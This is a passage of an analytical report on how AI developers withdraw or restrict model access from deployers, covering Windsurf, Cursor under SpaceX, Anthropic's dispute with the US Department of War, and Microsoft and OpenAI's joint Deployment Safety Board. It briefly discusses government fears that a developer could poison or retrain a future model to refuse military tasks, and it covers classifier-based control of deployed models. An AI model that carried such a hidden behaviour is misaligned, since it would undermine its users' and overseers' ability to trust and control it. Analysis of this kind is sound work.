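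According to VentureBeat, Bloomberg reported in May that OpenAI was in exclusive talks to buy Windsurf for up to $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that these reports were the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to use it for lasting partnerships.

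A shortage may have forced Anthropic to cut someone's supply, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf. Anthropic had already launched Claude 4 without giving Windsurf direct access, although it gave access to Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's Devin, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic had also been selling a competing tool, Claude Code, since February. Kaplan's reasons were all commercial, and Anthropic didn't accuse Windsurf of misuse or running an unsafe product.

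Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough to meet demand. It removed direct access to Claude for free and trial users and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Users could still reach Claude through Windsurf with an API key from their own Anthropic account, but this could be expensive. Akshat Agarwal, a Windsurf executive, said people who paid for other tools this way had reported spending the price of a Windsurf Pro subscription in a couple of hours. He also said that getting Claude back was users' top request, but that usage hadn't dropped significantly, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025).

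The cut also changed who could watch for misuse. A programmer with a personal key is Anthropic's own customer, so Anthropic can warn or block that person directly. But if the providers Windsurf turned to were cloud companies like AWS, Anthropic would have seen less of that traffic than before. There are no reports of resulting harm, but a developer that withdraws from a deployer for commercial reasons may see less of how people use its model.

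OpenAI never bought Windsurf. The exclusivity period expired, and on 11 July Google confirmed that it had hired Windsurf's chief executive and several researchers. On 14 July Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company. In a note to staff that day, Cognition's chief executive listed the Windsurf editor among the assets, "now with *full* access to the latest Claude models" (Wu (2025), in *Cognition’s acquisition of Windsurf*). Two days later, all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

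Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude for about six weeks because of a sale that didn't happen. It regained access because the buyer changed, without having to fix anything, whereas a toy maker that loses access over a faulty filter can at least work on the filter.

Neither company published its contract, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic used a termination right. It may just have supplied less capacity, which a contract that didn't guarantee an amount would probably allow. In that case, a long cure period or a narrow list of grounds for termination wouldn't have protected Windsurf.

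### OpenAI gives Cursor notice

In 2025 Anthropic named Cursor as an example of a lasting partnership. A year later, Cursor also changed hands. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. In June it announced that it would buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that its AI unit had been training a model jointly with Cursor for months. The AI unit and Cursor released Grok 4.5 together in July, and SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

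On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. It explained the decision in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Cursor's custom contract gave OpenAI "a limited time window to cancel it after a change of control", and OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice the contract allowed. The shutoff date was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, which suggests a 90-day limit, although OpenAI hasn't published the change-of-control clause.

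A clause like this lets a developer end the contract without showing that the deployer has done anything wrong. But the right expires, so the developer has to decide quickly. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost this right and might later have had to prove a breach. A developer therefore has reason to give notice even if it would prefer to negotiate, because it can still extend the deadline or make a new agreement.

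Cursor's users kept the OpenAI models they already had, but OpenAI said it would not provide future ones, including Astra. Programmers could continue with their own API keys after the shutoff, as they could at Windsurf. Cursor could choose an earlier end date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

Musk replied on X, "I couldn't care less." Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become an executive at SpaceX, was more conciliatory. He said that Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter and that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business" (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026).

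On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to the French technology site Clubic. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December OpenAI announced on X that it had "reached a new agreement with SpaceX" that kept its models in Grok Build and would bring Astra to more developers and businesses. It said "important technical progress" by the two teams had made this possible. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces the posts. OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX and its users may use the models and their outputs, alongside improvements to OpenAI's own safeguards. Reuters (2026) reported that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

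### Safety and competition in OpenAI's reasons

In its August notice, OpenAI complained about past conduct and raised a concern about a future model. It said that Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022 and is now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI, and linked to a 2023 New York Times article as evidence. According to the version in the Las Vegas Sun, OpenAI had been paying about $2 million a year for a feed of every tweet to help build ChatGPT, but Musk thought this was too little and cut OpenAI off.

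In that dispute, Twitter was the supplier and OpenAI was the customer that lost access. OpenAI added that Twitter had broken many other contracts. In one lawsuit from that period, the software company Imply Data claimed that Twitter had refused to honour a multi-year contract (Blumberg (2022)). These disputes were about money and are not evidence that a Musk company would use a model dangerously. They have some bearing on safety, though, because a usage policy is also a promise, and OpenAI has to rely on it wherever it can't monitor the product itself.

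OpenAI's complaint about xAI concerned training. On 30 April 2026, Musk testified that xAI had to some extent "distilled" OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). OpenAI considers distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another, a violation of its terms of service and noted that xAI has similar terms.

This is mainly a complaint about competition, since distillation gives a rival some of the results of OpenAI's research at a much lower cost. Distillation could also matter for safety, because the new model might acquire some of the original's skills without the same filters or monitoring, but OpenAI didn't argue this in its notice. The purchase gave OpenAI more reason to worry about distillation, because Cursor shows programmers answers from OpenAI's models all day and Cursor's new owner was training its own coding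 models.

OpenAI's concern about Astra was the clearest safety ground. OpenAI said it had "a new level of accountability" for ensuring that customers used the model within its terms, and it linked to its page on critical cyber capabilities. A coding tool is an obvious place to misuse a model that is good at attacking software. But OpenAI could have dealt with this risk by withholding only Astra. It didn't claim that Cursor had suffered a safety failure, and it left its existing models running there for at least 76 days after the notice, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had thought the tool was dangerous.

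The market research firm IDC (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models, and that it turned access into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI hadn't mentioned this motive. The motive is plausible, but OpenAI could have been much harsher if it were set on driving programmers to Codex. It chose the latest shutoff date it could and let them use their own keys.

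Anthropic made the opposite decision about Cursor. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, an Anthropic co-founder said the company planned to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). A year earlier Anthropic had refused to sell Claude to Windsurf because OpenAI might buy it, but it was willing to supply Cursor when the maker of Grok owned it. Anthropic already had a partnership with SpaceX and reportedly paid it $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. It also had less reason to distrust the new owner, because Musk's admission was about OpenAI's models. If Cursor's change of owner had created an obvious danger to the public, Anthropic would probably have been more cautious.

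### Did the notice win better safeguards?

OpenAI's threat to end the contract may have led SpaceX to accept stronger protections. In August OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms and refused to supply Astra. In December it agreed to supply Astra under stronger protections. Those on outputs match the complaint about distillation, and SpaceX had no obvious reason to offer them unprompted. OpenAI's mention of technical progress also suggests that the companies changed how the product works as well as the contract. For instance, they might have prevented SpaceX from storing OpenAI's answers for training, or given OpenAI a code for each user so that it could block an individual attacker. OpenAI hasn't said what the progress was. If it was something of this kind, the threat led the companies to work together on safeguards.

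Nobody outside the two companies can compare the new terms with the old ones. "Stronger protections" could mean regular audits, or just another paragraph forbidding something that OpenAI's terms of service already forbade. Clubic similarly wrote that it was impossible to know what would prevent another dispute. Some of the improvement may also have come from OpenAI's work on its own safeguards, which it would presumably have done anyway before offering Astra more widely.

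OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to return. Clubic summarised TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and had little to gain from abandoning a popular coding tool. SpaceX may have hoped to make OpenAI a large customer of its data centres, as Anthropic already was. If the two companies traded such concessions, OpenAI may have accepted weaker safeguards than it wanted in August.

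Truell's 5% figure also counts against the idea that the notice forced SpaceX to agree. A deployer has little reason to accept demanding terms if it would lose so little traffic and could move much of that to Claude or Grok. However, Truell published the figure just after the notice, when he had good reason to make the loss look small, and the figure is for August, before Astra was available. Windsurf's users kept working without direct access to Claude, but they requested that access more than anything else.

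The refusal to supply future models may therefore have mattered more than the shutoff date. SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for a tool valued partly for offering every leading model, and a competitor with Astra would have had an advantage over it. If the refusal did matter more, OpenAI might have obtained the same protections by withholding Astra and leaving the rest of the contract in place. Letting the deadline pass is consistent with this, but could equally mean the talks were going well.

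OpenAI's pressure probably got SpaceX to accept tighter terms on outputs. Those terms protect OpenAI from a competitor, but whether they also reduce the risk of cyberattacks depends on details that neither company has published. A sceptic could call the notice a hold-up, but without the financial terms we can't tell whether SpaceX also paid more.

### Relying on a supplier that competes with you

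Both tools got through their disputes partly because they already offered other developers' models. Windsurf could steer users to Gemini, and Cursor had Claude and Grok. A deployer with a single supplier would have suffered much more, particularly with only a week to prepare. A company that has to change models in a hurry is also likely to cut its safety testing short. Europe's rules on switching between cloud providers don't solve this. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that they only protect customers who choose to leave a provider.

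A negotiated change-of-control clause can help the deployer if it includes a long notice period. The clause in OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI leave without alleging a breach, but Cursor had at least 76 days to prepare, while Windsurf had less than a week. The clause also applied only once the purchase was complete, whereas Anthropic acted on reports that Windsurf might be sold. A deployer that expects to be sold one day could ask for a long notice period and a clause that applies only after the sale is complete, along with a commitment to supply a minimum capacity.

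It might also ask for access to future models, which both developers withheld. Access could matter for safety as well as sales, because developers sometimes fix a fault only in a newer model, as may have happened with the Kumma bear. A deployer limited to its supplier's older models has to work around their faults itself.

It is harder for a deployer to share details of a safety problem with a competitor than to buy a model from one. A toy maker risks little by sending OpenAI its talking bear's instructions and failed conversations, because OpenAI doesn't sell toys. Similar material from a coding tool could help the team behind Codex or Claude Code, especially if it came with an idea for a fix. OpenAI's standard agreement would let OpenAI use that idea freely, although Cursor's custom contract may have had better terms.

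The earlier reporting model can include this cost. Let *K* be what the deployer loses when its supplier learns its trade secrets from a report. Reporting then costs sL + H1 + K, and it is cheaper than silence when:

s < (dM + H0 − H1 − K) / L

With the toy maker's original figures and no trade secrets at stake, the threshold was 0.5. If K is $0.3 million, it falls to 0.35. If K is more than $1 million, the deployer is better off staying silent even if it is certain the developer won't cut it off. A promise of leniency may therefore not be enough to get a deployer with valuable secrets to report.

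The developer has similar worries about the deployer. To help Grok Build's engineers block attacks on Astra, OpenAI might have to tell them which requests get past its filters. But those engineers work for a company that trains competing models, and OpenAI had just said that it didn't trust that company to follow its terms. OpenAI would probably share as little as it could, even if more detail would help them fix the tool.

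Notice of termination makes both sides more reluctant to cooperate on safety problems, at least while they expect the contract to end. Between 28 August and 12 November, Cursor had little future business with OpenAI to protect by reporting a flaw, and OpenAI had less reason to spend its engineers' time on one. There is no public evidence that either held anything back, and their talks about a new agreement would have given them a reason to stay on good terms. A deployer with no prospect of a new contract wouldn't have that reason.

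A contract could reduce some of these risks by letting only the developer's safety staff read safety reports and forbidding them to pass the contents to anyone who works on a competing product. It could also keep those duties in force after termination, which OpenAI's standard agreement doesn't clearly do. A deployer might remove its own instructions from a report and send only the conversation, but that would make the fault harder to diagnose.

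## When the deployer can retaliate: Anthropic, OpenAI and the US Department of War

Cursor stood to lose OpenAI's models but had little power to hurt OpenAI in return. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) can seriously harm its suppliers. In early 2026, it told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on the use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. On the same day, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which relies more on technical controls.

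### What each side wanted in the contract

Much of what is public about the talks comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on the two sides' emails, memos and sworn statements. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

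That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits partly as safety measures. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, he wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also warned that a surveillance tool built on Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. The first two are claims about how a model fails, which its developer is well placed to know. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, an objection that engineers can't settle.

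The department held that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He later told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

The two sides also discussed exceptions to Anthropic's limits. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one. Michael described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Being able to call the developer's engineers might be useful when a model behaves strangely, but a commander would understandably not want to ask a company's permission during an operation. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic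 had sought any role beyond the usage policy.

### The deadline and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would name it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

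Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to do that.

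Nobody disputed that the department was free to move to another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. But several civilian agencies cut off Claude within hours, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used it. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

The department made its formal designations on 3 March, under two separate laws. Yet the next day, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft with the comment "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received one of the formal determinations on 19 March.

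### What a supplier risks by raising a concern

In the earlier reporting model, a deployer decides whether to tell its developer about a fault. A developer that supplies a powerful customer has to make a similar choice when it doubts that its AI model suits a particular task.

The customer's response can greatly change that choice. The department's agreement was worth up to $100 million a year to Anthropic, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Suppose that raising a concern carries a 10% chance of losing a $100 million contract, for an expected cost of $10 million. Adding a 1% chance of a blacklisting that costs $2 billion triples the expected cost to $30 million.

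One incident suggests that this risk is real. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software suppliers. Michael cited this as a reason for distrust, although Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic didn't object to that use. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else, but a developer has to ask questions of this kind to learn how its model performs.

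In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to adapt the service to the agency's work. The district court found nothing to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the result, but the government's lawyers repeatedly cited this episode, too, as grounds for distrust.

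The dispute didn't end all cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed several agencies on its new model, Mythos, before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access for defensive cybersecurity. Both sides wanted that work, and by then a court had temporarily blocked the ban. A supplier with nothing comparable to offer might have found the government less willing to talk.

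### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to pause the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial risk to one company against having courts manage military technology during a war. The court upheld the designation on 25 September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

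| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether bad intent is needed | In effect, yes | No |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract term |
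| Outcome | Struck down the designation and the wider ban | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

The rulings differ mainly because the courts applied different laws. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, had "no quarrel" with the California ruling's conclusions about bad motive (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But he held that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the department could reasonably fear that the company would train later versions to refuse military tasks.

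That reasoning matters for safety repairs because developers often fix dangerous behaviour by training a model to refuse. Under the ruling, such a fix can count as manipulation even if the developer makes it in good faith and announces it. The department must still decide that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security, so it won't treat every fix this way, but a developer can't rule it out. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

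The courts also disagreed about notice. In its risk memo, the department claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The district court concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected this misunderstanding if the department had shown it the memo first. Anthropic learned the department's reasons only after it sued. Belo had much the same complaint about Anthropic, but got its accounts back in less than a day. The D.C. Circuit thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough, because the department had a legitimate need to act quickly.

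After the September ruling, the department could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies could still use Claude. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court hadn't decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

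### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February, the day after the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It describes four protections:

- The models run only in the cloud, so the department can't install them on a weapon or other device.
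- OpenAI runs the safety stack, meaning the filters and other safeguards around the models, and can update its classifiers.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the department, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.
- The contract limits surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons.

The contract language that OpenAI published includes the "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic had refused. Most of its limits refer to the law or to the department's own rules. For example, the department can't use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause doesn't prevent this use where no such rule requires human control.

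OpenAI says later changes in the law won't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to current laws and policies. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of the weapons directive, but its reference to department policy has no date.

On 2 March OpenAI and the department amended their agreement to ban surveillance more clearly. The department may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying commercial data about them. The word "intentionally" leaves out a case Amodei had worried about, in which a model collects more than its user meant to. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI's page listed no further amendment in mid-June.

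OpenAI says that if the government breaks the terms, "as with any contract, we could terminate it", and that it doesn't expect this to happen. It doesn't describe an intermediate step, such as blocking one use while the two sides investigate. OpenAI controls the filters, so it might be able to do this in practice, but the published language doesn't cover whether the department would have to accept it.

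In an internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". The Information reported the memo, and the government later cited it in court. OpenAI argued that other developers had removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, which is close to how the district court described Anthropic's arrangement.

### Repairing a failure while the service runs

| | Claude Gov under Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's models under its agreement |
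|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Not the prompts, nor the risk scores that a monitoring tool records | Enough to check the limits independently, according to OpenAI |
| What it can change during use | Nothing in an installed model | Its classifiers and other safeguards |
| How a new model arrives | The department and cloud companies test it, and the department approves it | Not described in the published terms |
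| What the developer's staff do | Respond to the department's feedback and requests | Work with the department's users, with safety researchers involved |
| What enforces the limits | The contract alone | Technical controls and the contract |

Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a foreign suspect's contacts, and it adds private details about Americans the analyst didn't ask about. With Claude Gov, only the department can notice. It could send Anthropic an example and tighten its own instructions in the meantime, but a lasting change to the model would have to wait for Anthropic to train a new version and the department to test it.

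Under OpenAI's arrangement, a classifier might flag the answer. A cleared engineer could review the exchange with the analyst's team and add a filter to block such details, perhaps the same day. The analyst could keep using the model for everything else. In either case, a right to terminate would help only if the department refused to fix the problem, and exercising it would end the service that the engineers needed to test a repair.

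Continuing technical control is therefore better suited to finding and repairing faults. Whether it works depends on details that OpenAI hasn't published, including whether its staff can read classified exchanges and who decides when they disagree with the department. A classifier also can't always tell lawful from unlawful surveillance, because the difference may depend on a warrant that doesn't appear in the prompt. No public record shows OpenAI and the department repairing a fault in this way. The CDC's refused prompts are better evidence that joint repair can work, although the CDC is a civilian agency and was using an ordinary commercial model.

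More control also gives the developer more ways to interrupt the deployer's work. The same filter that removes private details could block an urgent, lawful request.

### Whether a supplier may halt military work

The department's main argument is that it can't make plans that depend on a tool a company might withdraw. MeriTalk reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument doesn't depend on suspecting the supplier of sabotage. A hospital might object in the same way to a supplier that could switch off the hospital's equipment over a disagreement about treatment.

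But the argument fits Anthropic's arrangement poorly, because Anthropic had no kill switch and the government stopped claiming in court that it did. By the summer, the government's lawyers said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future model. This second concern is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Still, the department decides when to install a new model, and it offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate.

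The department accepted OpenAI's terms, even though OpenAI has much more control over a running service than Anthropic had. Perhaps the department objected less to a supplier having control than to the risk that the supplier might use it against something the department considered lawful. Personal trust and politics may also have mattered. The department hasn't published a comparison of the two arrangements.

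The developers argue that a limit means little if nobody can detect or stop a breach. OpenAI used this argument to defend its technical controls, which it considers more enforceable than a usage policy. Anthropic's restrictions lacked such controls, so they depended on the department's willingness to keep its word and on the courts.

Even so, both sides acted as if the contract's wording mattered. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep two prohibitions that it couldn't enforce technically, and the department worked hard to remove them. Such prohibitions are weak, but they still have some force because a large organisation has lawyers and auditors who expect it to follow its contracts, and an employee who objects to a forbidden use can point to the clause.

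The two arguments are compatible with a remedy short of a shutdown. A contract could let the developer block one narrow use while the rest of the service continues, and require both sides to investigate within a day. For uses where even a brief interruption could lead to deaths, it could require the developer to alert a senior official and let the department decide. Neither company has published terms like these.

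### Federal terms on withdrawal

Hegseth's January memorandum indirectly restricts a supplier's power to suspend or terminate, because a supplier can cite far fewer breaches if its contract allows any lawful use. The memorandum applies to the department's AI contracts, not to those of civilian agencies.

The federal version of OpenAI's standard agreement, approved two months after the ban, goes further by narrowing the grounds for suspension and requiring OpenAI to keep performing during a dispute. At least one federal contract therefore restricts a developer's right to suspend or terminate.

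The D.C. Circuit's ruling could discourage suppliers from keeping such rights. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "deny" the government the use of a product. The National Law Review suggests that the government could therefore designate an ordinary software company because it can cut off a customer that doesn't pay, or because it can push updates and so might "manipulate" its product. These are a commentator's predictions about cases the court didn't decide, but a cautious supplier might still give up its suspension right, or its ability to send quick fixes, to avoid designation.

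Once the government has excluded a supplier, a clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, forbids contractors to provide or use the excluded product in performing the contract. The National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. Deployers that had no part in the dispute may therefore stop working with Anthropic, ending any joint work on safety problems.

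Congress may add a duty to report incidents. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Such a duty could protect a supplier that raises a problem, because the department would find it harder to treat a required report as hostile. But a supplier can report only what it can see, and Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts under the Claude Gov arrangement.

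## A partner with lasting rights: Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models is far more secure than FoloToy's or Cursor's was. Its licence runs for years. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and for years it was the only cloud provider for OpenAI's models. It sells the models to other companies through its Azure cloud service and uses them in its own products, including the search engine Bing. If fear of losing access is what stops deployers from reporting problems, Microsoft should be among the most willing to report them.

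### What each side can withdraw

The licence's one weak point used to be that Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology without breaking any rule. This would happen if OpenAI created artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI's board would decide whether AGI had been reached, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains. The definition left plenty of room for argument. A history of the clause by the programmer Willison quotes a report that the companies' documents also tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion.

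The companies changed this in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business, leaving Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify it. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI had been verified. In April 2026 the companies removed AGI from the terms, and Microsoft (2026) set out the replacement terms.

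| | Announced October 2025 | Announced April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is ending transfers, except those Microsoft needs to sell products |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Nobody, because it no longer affects the terms |
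| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sales through other clouds | API products on Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." By then the AGI clause still threatened the payments, the exclusivity and the research methods, but not Microsoft's use of the models, since the October terms covered those made after AGI. The Irish Times also wrote that Microsoft keeps a licence after 2032, but the companies have announced one only through that year.

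Microsoft and OpenAI reached the April terms after a serious dispute. OpenAI had agreed to sell products through Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in it, and Microsoft objected. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft did not take legal action. Neither company cut the other off, and both made concessions.

OpenAI can still withhold its research methods. Microsoft's rights cover the models' weights and fine-tuning code, so its engineers should be able to examine a faulty model and retrain it. But they may have to ask OpenAI how it trained the model, and OpenAI now has to share only what Microsoft needs for its business. An explanation of a dangerous fault would probably qualify, although that isn't clear from the announced terms.

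Neither company has published the full contract, but it probably lets each side terminate for a serious breach. OpenAI would find that right hard to use against Microsoft, its largest shareholder, from which it has agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services. OpenAI would also face practical difficulties, because a few teams inside Microsoft had the model's code and weights, according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times. Microsoft also runs its own filters on Azure, whereas OpenAI kept control of the filters in its agreement with the Department of War.

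A lasting partner can also limit what the developer does for safety. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another developer, and help it instead, if that developer comes closer to building AGI safely. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this promise his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a developer, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation.

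### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint procedure for reviewing risky releases since 2021, which Microsoft described in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and their joint Deployment Safety Board must review any model that crosses one before it is first released or used in a product. Staff document for the board how they have identified, measured and managed the risks, and include results from adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. By the time of the paper, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft does a second review on its own, of the finished product and its safeguards.

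OpenAI's standard agreement gives a toy maker nothing comparable. Microsoft and OpenAI both examine the evidence before anyone is hurt, and the second review can catch faults that arise only in the product.

Much less is public about the board's powers. In that description, Microsoft didn't name the members or say how many each company appoints, what the thresholds are or what happens if the companies disagree. OpenAI has said that the board will "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", which implies it can also refuse. In August 2024, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI what the threshold was, how the board reached decisions and who could veto a release (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The companies didn't mention the board when they announced the 2025 and 2026 terms, so it may no longer have this role.

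The joint board apparently withheld approval at least sometimes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

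### The Bing test in India

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed the board. He said Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. In his account, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

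Microsoft denied this at first. In the original version of the article, which the NZ Herald republished, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said the company first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

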